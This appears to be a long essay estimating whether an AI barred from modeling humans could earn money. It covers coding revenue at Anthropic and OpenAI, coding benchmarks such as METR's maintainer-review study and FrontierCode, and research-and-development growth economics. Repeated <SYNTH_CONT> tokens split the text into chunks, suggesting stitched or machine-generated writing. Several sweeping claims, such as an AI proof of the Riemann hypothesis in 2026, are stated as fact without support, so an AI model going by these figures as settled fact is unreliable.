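Later news reports revised down OpenAI's revenue figure for September. You and Bye report that OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year, and two more months at that pace would have taken it from $40 billion to roughly $50 billion by the end of October. For sales through cloud companies, OpenAI counts only its own share, while Anthropic counts the full price, so comparing Anthropic's $80 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion somewhat exaggerates Anthropic's lead. Together, the two companies take in roughly $130 billion a year.

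Anthropic's last official figure for Claude Code's annualized revenue, given in February, was about $2.5 billion. TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, estimated $15.1 billion for August 10, according to 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a Chinese article comparing Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. The estimate would be 23 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the time.

Coding as a whole probably brings in more than that, because other companies also pay Anthropic to run their programming tools on Claude. Amplifying mentions an estimate by an employee of Cursor, which makes such a tool, that Cursor alone provided 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue before Claude Code came out. Some Claude Code use isn't coding, which causes a smaller error in the other direction. Anthropic has found its use shifting toward tasks that include data analysis and documents that contain no code. AI Tool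 Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* gives Claude Code 50 to 60 percent of the company's revenue, but it has no clear source for this, and the TickerTrends estimate contradicts it. The figure is more believable as an upper limit for all coding. A range of 25 to 60 percent of Anthropic's revenue seems reasonable for coding.

A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures falls inside that range. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that Menlo questioned nearly 400 people who oversee AI spending at American companies and combined their answers with its own market model. It estimated that businesses spent $77.3 billion on AI applications in 2026, including $34.0 billion (44 percent) on coding and $25.0 billion on chatbots. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and has an interest in how large this market looks, so its figures are more useful as a rough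 indication than as a measurement. They also exclude consumer spending.

OpenAI hasn't published the share of its revenue that comes from coding. The share should be smaller than Anthropic's because OpenAI has a much larger consumer business, though *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter. Menlo put combined spending on Claude Code and Codex at $24.0 billion. Subtracting TickerTrends' $15.1 billion for Claude Code leaves about $9 billion for Codex, a little under a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. This figure is rough, because Menlo estimated a year's spending while TickerTrends annualized a recent period's. Codex's revenue also doesn't all come from coding. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI data showing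 a 137-fold rise in use by people who aren't developers. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, also sells models to other makers of coding tools. Coding might account for 15 to 35 percent of its revenue.

On revenues of $80 billion and $50 billion, these ranges mean coding brings in between $28 billion and $66 billion a year, or roughly a fifth to a half of the two companies' combined revenue.

### What a restricted system would give up

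The remaining unknown is how much customers pay to use general assistants for technical work other than software, such as chemistry, engineering calculations and mathematics. Neither company reports it. Sacra finds that Anthropic does not separately disclose any commercially significant revenue from scientific research. Engineers and scientists earn a little under 4 percent of American wages, so a reasonable but rough guess is that this work brings in 2 to 10 percent of AI revenue.

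| | If it can sell coding | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of current AI revenue open to a restricted system | 22–60% | 2–10% |
| Share forgone | 40–78% | 90–98% |
| Revenue forgone, out of $130 billion a year | $52–101 billion | $117–127 billion |
| Revenue left to compete for | $29–78 billion | $3–13 billion |

The estimate treats all AI revenue from outside coding and other technical work as lost. That is a little pessimistic, because a restricted system might be able to look up some simple facts or tidy some data. But the bottom row shows the size of the market, not a forecast of sales. General assistants already hold that market, so a restricted system would have to win customers from them.

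Without coding, a restricted system would earn very little in today's market compared with a general assistant. The top of the range, $13 billion a year, is still as much as OpenAI was earning from all its products as recently as August 2025. With coding, even the low estimate is more than twice that. The most important uncertainty in the table is whether a restricted system can write commercial software without modeling the people who will use it. That ability is worth between $26 billion and $65 billion a year.

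The mix of AI revenue may also change quickly. Two years ago, coding was barely a separate market. You and Bye suggest that revenue growth may have accelerated this year because coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025, and that growth could slow unless AI passes another, such as automating office work broadly. There are early signs that AI might do so. Rijo reports that, according to the S-1, businesses and other users took up Cowork faster than they had taken up Claude Code at the same stage. SemiAnalysis expects office work to repeat what happened in coding.

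Programming may have come first among AI's paid uses because a computer can test whether code runs, which gives AI developers a clear signal to train on. If so, other technical work with measurable results might come next, and a restricted system's share of the market would hold up. But if AI spending comes to be divided among kinds of work as wages are, software and other technical work would together fall to about a tenth of it. A tenth of a much larger market could still be more than a restricted system could earn today, but the restricted system would look like a worse investment than a general assistant, which would sell to the other nine-tenths as well.

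## Whether commercial software can be written without modeling users

Most of the revenue a restricted system could earn today would come from coding, but companies also pay programmers to find out what customers want, design screens, test, check each other's work and keep old programs running. An AI with no model of humans could do some of these jobs very well and others hardly at all.

### The stages of a project

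A commercial project usually begins with working out what the customer wants. Suppose a hospital asks for a better way to schedule nurses. The developer has to find out who draws up the schedule now, why nurses keep swapping shifts without telling anyone, and whether the head of nursing or the finance office will judge the new system. Little of this is written down, and people often don't know what they want until they see a version they don't like.

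Some projects fail at this stage, though nobody has a reliable figure for how often. The best-known numbers come from the Standish Group's 1994 CHAOS report, which surveyed American IT managers. Their most common explanations for canceled projects were incomplete requirements (13 percent of answers) and lack of user involvement (12 percent). These are opinions, and researchers have long criticized how the firm defined success and failure.

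An AI without a human model could still help by noticing gaps in a customer's request. *ClarEval* (2026) tests how well coding agents ask questions when a clear problem has been made vague by removing the goal, leaving out a constraint or swapping exact terms for loose ones. If a customer asks for a sorted list without giving the order, an AI can find the gap by logic alone. Deciding which gaps to ask about needn't involve psychology either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect whether a coding agent finishes its task. But to fill a gap without asking, the AI needs some idea of what the customer wants.

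Interface design depends even more on a model of people. A designer has to predict what people will notice, where they will look for a button and what they will press by accident. Companies often replace some of this prediction by showing two versions of a page to thousands of people and keeping the one that gets more clicks. That doesn't help a restricted system much, because an AI that trains on the results learns how to get people to click, which is close to the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep from it. Software that only other programs use mostly avoids the problem.

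Writing a program may not require modeling humans once someone has specified exactly what it should do. For example, a compiler has to translate a program into another language without changing its behavior, a numerical library has to solve equations to within a stated error, and an optimized kernel (a small routine that a chip runs billions of times) has to be correct and fast. AI is already good at such work. Berkeley researchers deleted the main contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers and had AI agents try to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original on 28 of them, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*.

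A computer can run tests without knowing anything about people, but choosing the tests takes some idea of what users will do, such as pressing "pay" twice when a page is slow. Feeding the program huge amounts of random input finds some of the same faults without that knowledge. In security, guessing that an employee will open a fake invoice requires a model of people, but a proof that no input can make a program leak its memory holds for every attacker, regardless of what they are thinking. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British government research program on mathematically verified systems, cites seL4, a small operating-system core with proofs of this kind. seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on real machines, including a piloted helicopter.

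Other people also matter in review and maintenance. A colleague reads each change before accepting it and cares whether the names make sense and the comments explain the code. Years later, someone else has to work out why the program rounds one customer's invoices differently. The customer's accountant may have insisted on it, and the only record may be a comment with somebody's initials.

### What tests miss and reviewers notice

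*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares automatic tests with human review. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in which an AI succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of those, so METR scaled the AI results to that figure. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

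That gap doesn't measure the value of modeling humans, because all five AI models could do it. Maintainers rejected some fixes for not solving the problem or for breaking something else, which a better engineer could avoid without understanding people. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. METR adds that the AI models got only one try, while human developers can revise their work after criticism, and that better instructions could probably prevent many of the rejections.

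METR's *Research Update* (2025) is smaller but more detailed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR staff checked 15 of its attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the project's tests. All four had too few new tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, two had other weaknesses such as hard-to-read code, and one still didn't work properly. A restricted system could learn to get formatting and test coverage right, because formatting follows fixed rules and a computer can measure how much of a program its tests cover. It would have more trouble with documentation and readability, which depend on a reader. METR estimated that each passing attempt would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time the original programmers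 had needed for the average task.

Models have improved much since then, and Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a harder test called FrontierCode. Maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Ordinary tests check whether the program works. Other automatic checks limit how much the AI may change and confirm that its new tests fail on the old, faulty code. A language model grades softer qualities such as readability.

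In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. Users would have seen the same text, but the solution failed because a later change to where the function sends its output would not have affected the rest of the warning. An experienced colleague would notice this kind of problem, but an AI could learn about it without thinking about the colleague, because it concerns how the code would behave after a change.

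Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more criteria that the instructions don't state, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Cognition finds that models follow long, careful specifications very well but have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unstated constraints.

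MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, measures how well AI can write software when it doesn't have to infer what users want. The AI can run an existing program and read its documentation, but it can't see the code, and it has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best attempts at the toolkit passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, though the models may have seen the original code in training. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 had the highest score at the test's launch, 56 percent, and that no model could rebuild the most complex programs.

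The most direct evidence on user models comes from *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which paired a coding agent with a second agent that tracked what the user wanted. The researchers rewrote the 500 SWE-bench problems as vague requests and had another AI play the users, based on profiles of real developers. Using Claude Sonnet 4 and records of each user's earlier sessions, the pair solved 59.7 percent of the problems, compared with 18.1 percent for the coding agent alone. On a different set of vague requests with no earlier sessions, the pair solved 63.4 percent and the coding agent alone solved 51.9 percent.

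Sonnet 4 has a model of humans whether or not it works with a second agent, so these figures don't show how a restricted system would do. A system without one might score below 18.1 percent on the vague requests. But some of the second agent's suggestions in a trial with 17 professional developers were simple, such as adding tests for a new function and keeping edits small. The developers accepted 86 percent of its suggestions at least in part. A developer could write such preferences in a file once, and a restricted system could follow them as rules.

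### Learning to program from human code

A restricted system would first have to learn to program, and today's coding models learned from the code, comments, bug reports and arguments that people wrote. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people wrote the problem reports and fixes in open-source projects to work with each other, often over long exchanges. A developer could leave out the discussions, delete the comments and replace every name with a random one, but the code would still reveal something about people. For example, a program checks for an empty password box because people sometimes leave it empty.

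Alternatively, the AI could learn by running programs and seeing what happens. Training by trial and error has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev used this method to find faster sorting routines with no human code to copy, and the maintainers of a standard C++ library adopted them. But those routines were tiny, and no public example exists of an AI that learned to write large programs this way. A developer might get further with tasks like MirrorCode's, since almost any existing program can supply unlimited correct answers without anyone having to judge them. The AI would still pick up hints about people from what the programs do, but far fewer than from reading programmers' discussions.

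### One request as a complaint and as a specification

One of the 18 tasks in METR's 2025 study was to write a function that cuts a piece of text at a given position without breaking up emoji. The task is real, but suppose it had started with this invented complaint from a user named Priya:

> I put my family next to my name and your app turned us into one guy. Please fix.

The app shows only the first eight characters of a name, as counted by the programming language JavaScript. Priya had typed her name, a space and the emoji of a family of four. The emoji looks like one character, but the computer stores it as a man, a woman, a girl and a boy joined by three invisible characters, which JavaScript counts as eleven units. Her name and the space take up six of the eight units and the man takes up the other two, so the app cuts off the rest of the family.

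Finding that cause is technical work, and a restricted system could do it if someone gave it the name Priya typed and the name the app displayed. Choosing the remedy is different. A higher limit would help Priya but not somebody with a longer name. Banning emoji would stop this complaint and start others. Counting characters as people see them is probably best, but that is a judgment about what users expect. (The Unicode standard for text has rules for which symbols readers see as one character, so once somebody has chosen this remedy, an AI can follow the rules without knowing anything about readers.)

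The task description is only a few sentences long. It gives the function's name, its three required inputs (the text, a start and an end) and the requirement that it handle emoji correctly, unlike JavaScript's built-in function. The original programmer's 26 tests specify the details. A family emoji counts as one character, and a negative position counts backward from the end of the text. If the start comes after the end, the result is empty. If the end is beyond the last character, the function stops at the last character.

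Suppose it takes an hour to trace Priya's problem and agree on a remedy, and another half hour to write the description and tests. Programmers in METR's study averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the specification would take about as long as the programming. Writing down everything a reviewer might care about takes far longer. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, though much of that went into catching cheats and allowing for different good solutions, work an ordinary customer could skip.

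### Having people write the specifications

A company could have its own staff do this work and give the restricted system only finished specifications. In Priya's case, suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and either kind of AI costs $5. With a restricted system, the company would pay $150 for the specification, $25 for a quick check of the result and $5 for the AI, or $180 in all. Without AI, it would pay about $230 to diagnose the problem, agree on a remedy and program it, so the restricted system is worth buying if the alternative is no AI. But an engineer could also paste the complaint into a general assistant and spend half an hour checking the result, for a total of $55. The company would spend more than that with the restricted system even if the system were free, because the specification alone costs $150.

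Larger projects have the same problem. The $251 spent on Opus 4.7 to rebuild the bioinformatics toolkit would pay for about two and a half hours of the engineer's time, and writing a specification for 16,000 lines of new software would take much longer. The restricted system would also be slower, because even if the AI finished the code overnight, a team might need three weeks to write the specification. Customers also change their minds when they see the result. A general assistant can show them a rough version the same day and revise it in response to their complaints, but with a restricted system each complaint has to go back through the people who write the specifications.

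*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that language models can already draft specifications, from informal to fully mathematical ones. It calls the gap between what users intend and what programs do the bottleneck in making AI-written code reliable. But those language models contain models of humans. A company that uses a general assistant to turn complaints into specifications would usually have it write the code as well, unless safety or the law gave it a reason to use separate systems.

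The extra labor matters less when customers need a careful specification anyway. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the work of proving software correct, trust will depend on the specifications, which people will have to understand and check. Chip designers and makers of pacemakers, aircraft controls and encryption software need careful specifications whatever AI they use, so a restricted system adds little or no labor for them. It also adds little or none for a bank that wants to move an old payments program into a modern language, because the old program can serve as most of the specification, as in MirrorCode.

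Customers who specify precisely what they want are probably a minority of the coding market. In Anthropic's data on chat and office work, calculations and translations leave the AI the least to decide, while apps and websites leave it much more. Kinds of output that leave more to the AI also tend to use more tokens (a correlation of 0.68), so vague requests probably bring in more money than precise ones. Nobody publishes figures on how much coding revenue comes from precisely specified work. If we guess 10 to 30 percent, a restricted system could compete for about $3 billion to $20 billion of the $28 billion to $66 billion that coding brings in each year. Including other technical work, its total market would be about $6 billion to $33 billion.

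## The value of automating research against the value of automating other work

The market for technical AI may be small because laboratories pay for it as a tool, at a price far below the value of what they discover with it. Hubinger's optimism rested on the value of those discoveries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that people overrate that value. Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI able to do all research and development (R&D), and used only for that, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. But they think the same AI would be worth much more in ordinary jobs.

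### How much growth comes from research

Between 1988 and 2022, *labor productivity*, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9 percent a year in the United States. About half of that growth came from *capital deepening* (more equipment and other capital per worker). *Total factor productivity*, the part that neither capital nor a better-trained workforce explains, grew by about 0.8 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private research with 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add about 0.2 points for public research, using an estimate from Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). Together, private and public research account for 0.4 points, or about a fifth of labor productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett credit much of the remainder to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

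This method probably gives research too little credit. The official 0.2 points cover only *spillovers*, the value that one company's research creates for other companies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the total effect also includes the gains to whoever owns the research, which official accounts treat as a kind of capital. A yearly index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* tables puts those gains at about 0.13 points a year since 1987. On the other hand, the December 2025 version of Fieldhouse and Mertens attributes a fifth of total factor productivity growth to government research, rather than the quarter Erdil and Barnett used. With the growth rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) release, private and public research together come to about 0.5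 points out of 2.0, or a quarter.

How economists treat machines makes a bigger difference. Suppose a better chip design makes factories more productive, and their owners spend the extra income on equipment. Official accounts credit the growth from that equipment to capital deepening, although nobody would have bought it without the design. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives capital no separate credit because it has grown roughly in step with output. Of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth in output per person since the 1950s, Jones attributes 1.0 to new ideas, 0.5 to education, 0.2 to more people working and 0.3 to putting people in jobs that suit their talents, as discrimination declined. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 1.0 is what remains after subtracting everything else, so it includes ideas that no research budget paid for.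 Formal research therefore probably accounts for between a fifth and a half of growth.

### More researchers or more of everyone else

Erdil and Barnett compare research with other work using *output elasticity*, the percentage by which output rises when the economy gets one percent more of something. For labor in general it is about 0.6, so one percent more work produces about 0.6 percent more output. For research they estimate about a fifth of that, or 0.12.

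They also try an assumption more favorable to research, that it causes all growth in total factor productivity. For this they draw on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that steady productivity growth takes ever more researchers. In that paper's model, productivity growth equals the growth in research effort divided by β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. A 2017 version of the work put β at 3.4 for the whole American economy, which gives research an elasticity of 1/3.4, or about 0.3. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) arrived at 0.38 by dividing productivity growth of 1.61 percent a year by growth in research effort of 4.2 percent.

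| | Elasticity | Rise in output if the amount doubles | Gain from one extra worker (ordinary worker = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor in general | 0.6 | 52% | 1 |
| Research, Erdil and Barnett | 0.12 | 9% | 4 |
| Research, Bloom and colleagues | 0.3 | 23% | 10 |
| Research, Fernald and Jones | 0.38 | 30% | 13 |

By every estimate, doubling all labor raises output more than doubling research does. But the United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so doubling research takes far fewer workers. Suppose an economy has 2,000 ordinary workers and 100 researchers, all paid the same, and a developer can supply only ten AI workers. In ordinary jobs, they would add 0.5 percent to the labor supply and 0.3 percent to output. In research, they would add 10 percent to the research staff and, by Erdil and Barnett's elasticity, about 1.2 percent to output, four times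 as much. Their conclusion holds if AI labor is plentiful enough to fill most jobs, but while it is scarce, it may be better used in research.

The gains from research also take longer to arrive. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that productivity responds clearly to new public research money only after 8 to 15 years. If the gains from research arrived 20 years later than those from ordinary work, discounting them at 5 percent a year would cut research's advantage from four times to about one and a half times.

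### What research jobs involve

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will master research before it masters most other jobs. They reviewed the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O\*NET, the US occupational database, and judged that only six need nothing beyond language, logic and mathematics. Only one of those six is among the five most important. Most of the rest involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, running electron microscopes or directing studies. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classed much of the work as needing physical presence or complex use of software.

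A restricted system would do worse than that count suggests. The six tasks are standardizing drug doses and manufacturing methods, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, conferring with health officials, and advising physicians and other professionals. All but the first depend on what students, readers, funders or clients know and want. A restricted system could do one of the 14 tasks by itself and help with parts of others, such as analyzing data from a study that people ran. Medical science is probably an unusually bad field for such a system, and mathematics would be much better.

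The count is also crude. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) says that O\*NET describes research too broadly for tracking automation. It breaks AI research into more than sixty smaller tasks, such as catching problems during a training run, and rates how far AI has taken over each one on a scale from 0 to 5. A yes-or-no count misses partial automation, including work that an AI mostly does while a person supervises.

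### The bottleneck formula

If people have to do part of the work, that part limits how much even a brilliant AI can speed up research. Let *s* be the share of research time that goes to work AI can't do. If AI does everything else instantly, a project still takes *s* times as long as before, so research becomes at most 1/*s* times as fast. If AI does the rest *k* times as fast as people do, the speedup is 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

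Suppose a medical project takes 14 months, one for each task on the list. A general assistant that did six of the tasks instantly would leave eight months of work, making research 1.75 times as fast. With an elasticity between 0.12 and 0.3, a permanent speedup of that size across all research would eventually raise output by 7 to 18 percent. A restricted system that did one task instantly would leave 13 months of work. Research would be 1.08 times as fast, and output would rise by 1 to 2 percent.

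The formula assumes that the laboratory runs as many experiments as before. But an AI that predicts which compounds will fail lets scientists skip some experiments, much as AlphaFold can save a biologist from having to measure a protein's shape. If good predictions also cut the work that needs more than reasoning from eight months to four, nine months of work would remain with the restricted system, and research would be 1.56 times as fast. Most of the system's value might therefore come from choosing experiments well, which it could do without modeling humans.

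The bottleneck probably applies to AI research too, even though better AI could write still better AI. Erdil and Barnett think such runaway progress would be about as likely as not if it took only researchers' effort. But it probably also takes experiments, which need more chips. They point to American factories, where labor can replace machinery only to a limited extent. If researchers' effort were equally limited in replacing experiments, the acceleration would stop before software became ten times as efficient.

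Some economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat tasks as links in a chain, so even if some tasks produce unlimited output, the rest limit the total. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of these weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that this idea explains much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), replying in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because the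 blogger expects automation to come sooner.

Weak links are a bigger problem for a restricted system than for a general assistant, whichever forecast is right. A general assistant may eventually learn to do the tasks that hold research up, but a restricted system can never do the ones that involve people, because its developer has ruled them out.

### The prediction in 2026

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it took over research completely. By December 2026 it had done neither, so the prediction is still open. But AI has advanced much faster in parts of research than in most ordinary work. In 2026 it proved a series of famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every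 step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Laboratories still needed people to prepare samples and look after instruments.

This fits Erdil and Barnett's account of which tasks are hard, since mathematics is almost entirely abstract reasoning, but it fits less well with their view that AI would master research late. Progress on ordinary work has been similarly uneven, with AI well ahead in programming compared with management. How easily a computer can check the result seems to predict progress better than whether the job is research, which is encouraging for a restricted system.

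Their business advice has held up better. They expected AI companies to earn more from ordinary office tasks than from models built to assist scientists. Coding, which is mostly an ordinary job, probably earns OpenAI and Anthropic at least twice as much as all other technical work. Some research results, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, have no obvious buyer.

### What research returns to society

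Research can be a small part of growth and still an excellent investment, because it costs so little. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, divide its benefits by its costs for the economy as a whole, which automatically includes failed projects and spillovers. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University. Charles Jones of Stanford wrote or co-wrote the other works by a Jones.) Their formula is

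benefit per dollar = (*g*/*r*) ÷ (*x*/*y*)

where *g* is the growth that a year of research produces, *r* is the rate at which society discounts the future, and *x*/*y* is research spending as a share of output. The United States spends about 2.7 percent of its output on research, and output per person grows by about 1.8 percent a year. If research causes all of that growth, each year's research makes the country 1.8 percent richer for good. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that is worth 36 percent of one year's output today, and 36 divided by 2.7 is 13.3. A dollar of research returns $13.30.

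Jones and Summers test reasons why this estimate might be too high. Assuming an average delay of 20 years, which they consider extremely conservative, lowers the return to $4.90. Many ideas are useless until companies build them into new equipment, and counting all investment in additional capital per worker as a cost of innovation lowers the return to $4.00. Other adjustments raise it. The range in an earlier version of the paper was $4 to $20, according to a summary by ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank.

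Erdil and Barnett would reject the assumption that research causes all growth. But replacing the 1.8 points in the formula with their 0.4 still gives about $3 for each dollar, or $1.10 with the 20-year delay, so their argument is compatible with spending more on research. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense government research and conclude that the government funds too little of it. Jones and Summers's figures are averages, though, and adding many AI researchers would probably bring lower returns because they would use up the easier ideas and duplicate each other's work.

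Output also leaves out some of what people want from research, especially better health. Suppose a drug gives 100,000 retired people an extra year of good health, and each values that year at $100,000. The drug is worth $10 billion to them, but most of that wouldn't appear in national output, because retired people produce little that statisticians count. Anyone who hopes AI will cure diseases has reason to put the value of research above Erdil and Barnett's figures.

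Critics of Erdil and Barnett also point out that an exceptional researcher may achieve many times what a good one does, while an exceptional cashier rarely does. One great idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, so an AI that reasons brilliantly but makes mistakes might be very useful in science long before anyone would trust it with surgery. The elasticities can't capture this, because they come from periods when research grew mainly by adding more people of ordinary human ability. This is probably the best reason to think they understate what AI could do for research, but it applies mainly to having ideas, which a laboratory still has to test.

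A country that automated research on chips, cyberattacks and weapons might gain more power over its rivals than one that automated its shops and offices, even if its economy grew less. This would matter to a government deciding whether to sponsor a restricted system, but it would be a mistake to also count the same research as a boost to the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defense research raises productivity within 15 years, perhaps partly because so much of it is secret.

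### What a developer could charge

None of these returns is revenue. Erdil and Barnett note that most of the value of research goes to people other than the company that did it, which weakens the incentive to use AI for research. A developer that sells AI to laboratories faces a further limit, since a laboratory won't pay more for the AI than it expects to gain itself.

By a rough calculation, automating research could be worth far more to the economy than the AI's developer would earn from it. American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research. Suppose half of that pays researchers, and a restricted system can do one fourteenth of their work, as in the medical example. Wages for that work come to $36 billion a year. If the AI charges a tenth of what people cost, its developer takes in $3.6 billion. Research would go about 8 percent faster, and with Erdil and Barnett's low elasticity,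 output would eventually be 0.9 percent higher. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is worth about $270 billion a year, or 75 times the developer's revenue.

If the system could do half of researchers' work, revenue would rise to $25 billion and the eventual gain to $2.6 trillion a year, about a hundred times as much. These figures come from multiplying guesses together, and the gains could take decades to arrive. A company deciding whether to build the system would look mainly at the revenue, whether $3.6 billion or $25 billion. A government could count the eventual gains, minus whatever general assistants would have added to research anyway.

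## Why inventors keep little of the value they create

Inventors have rarely kept much of the value of their inventions, and economists have been explaining why since at least the 1960s. If automated research were worth 75 times as much to the economy as to the AI's developer, the developer would be in the same position.

### Why information is hard to sell

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) attributes the problem to the fact that inventors sell information. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. The first buyer can also copy it at almost no cost and sell it to everyone else. An inventor can avoid both problems by keeping the information secret and using it alone, but other firms might use it better, and a product on sale often reveals the secret.

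Patents make copying illegal, but Arrow doubted that any law could cover all the ways people benefit from an idea. If tests show that a certain metal resists heat, the discoverer might be able to charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. It would be much harder to charge a second inventor who heard the news, tried related metals and found a better one. Arrow expected basic research to be rewarded least, because its results are useful only for more research.

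Arrow also worked out what an inventor could earn if nobody could copy the invention. Manufacturers can go back to the old method, so they will pay at most what the invention saves them on each unit. Suppose a product costs $60 to make the old way, 40 units sell at that price, and each dollar off the price sells one more. If the invention lowers the cost to $50, the inventor does best by charging $10 a unit. The price stays at $60, and the inventor collects $400, which is the whole benefit. If the invention lowers the cost to $10, the inventor does best by charging $45 a unit and letting the price fall to $55. The inventor then collects $2,025, about 90 percent of the benefit, and buyers gain the other $210 or so. Real inventors keep far less, which suggests that copying and competition cost them more than any limit on what they can charge.

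### Why factories and sales teams matter

An invention usually needs a factory, a sales force and customer support before it earns anything. Teece calls these *complementary assets* in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article. When an invention is easy to copy, the owners of these assets often make more from it than the inventor does.

Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which combines X-rays into cross-sectional pictures of the body. EMI, a British company better known for records, introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI couldn't provide either and was slow to realize how much they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's main features once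 it was on the market. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another company.

Much of what EMI lacked was the ability to work with people, such as by training hospital staff and keeping customers happy. An AI barred from modeling humans might have helped design the scanner, but it could have done little to support the people who used it. A general assistant could write the training manual and answer the hospital's questions. The restriction therefore keeps an AI out of much of the work that, according to Teece, determines who profits.

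Complementary assets matter less when an invention is hard to copy. Teece contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola, which is easy to protect, with the almost unprotectable simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources. A restricted system might produce inventions of both kinds.

### How much inventors keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of innovation in American business between 1948 and 2001. He didn't add up individual inventions. New technology lowers costs, so if innovators kept the whole benefit, prices would stay the same and profits would rise by as much as costs fell. If they kept none of it, prices would fall as fast as costs. By comparing productivity growth with profits above a normal return on capital, Nordhaus estimated that innovators start with about 7 percent of the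 benefit and lose about a fifth of what they have left each year, as competitors catch up. Society keeps the benefit after the innovator's profits have gone. With future gains discounted at 9 percent a year, the innovator's share of the total is

0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2 percent

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, repeated the exercise for major industries and again found that innovators keep a tiny fraction of the value they create. But the method counts all productivity growth as innovation, including better management and other improvements that nobody could have charged for, so people who set out to invent something probably keep more than 2.2 percent.

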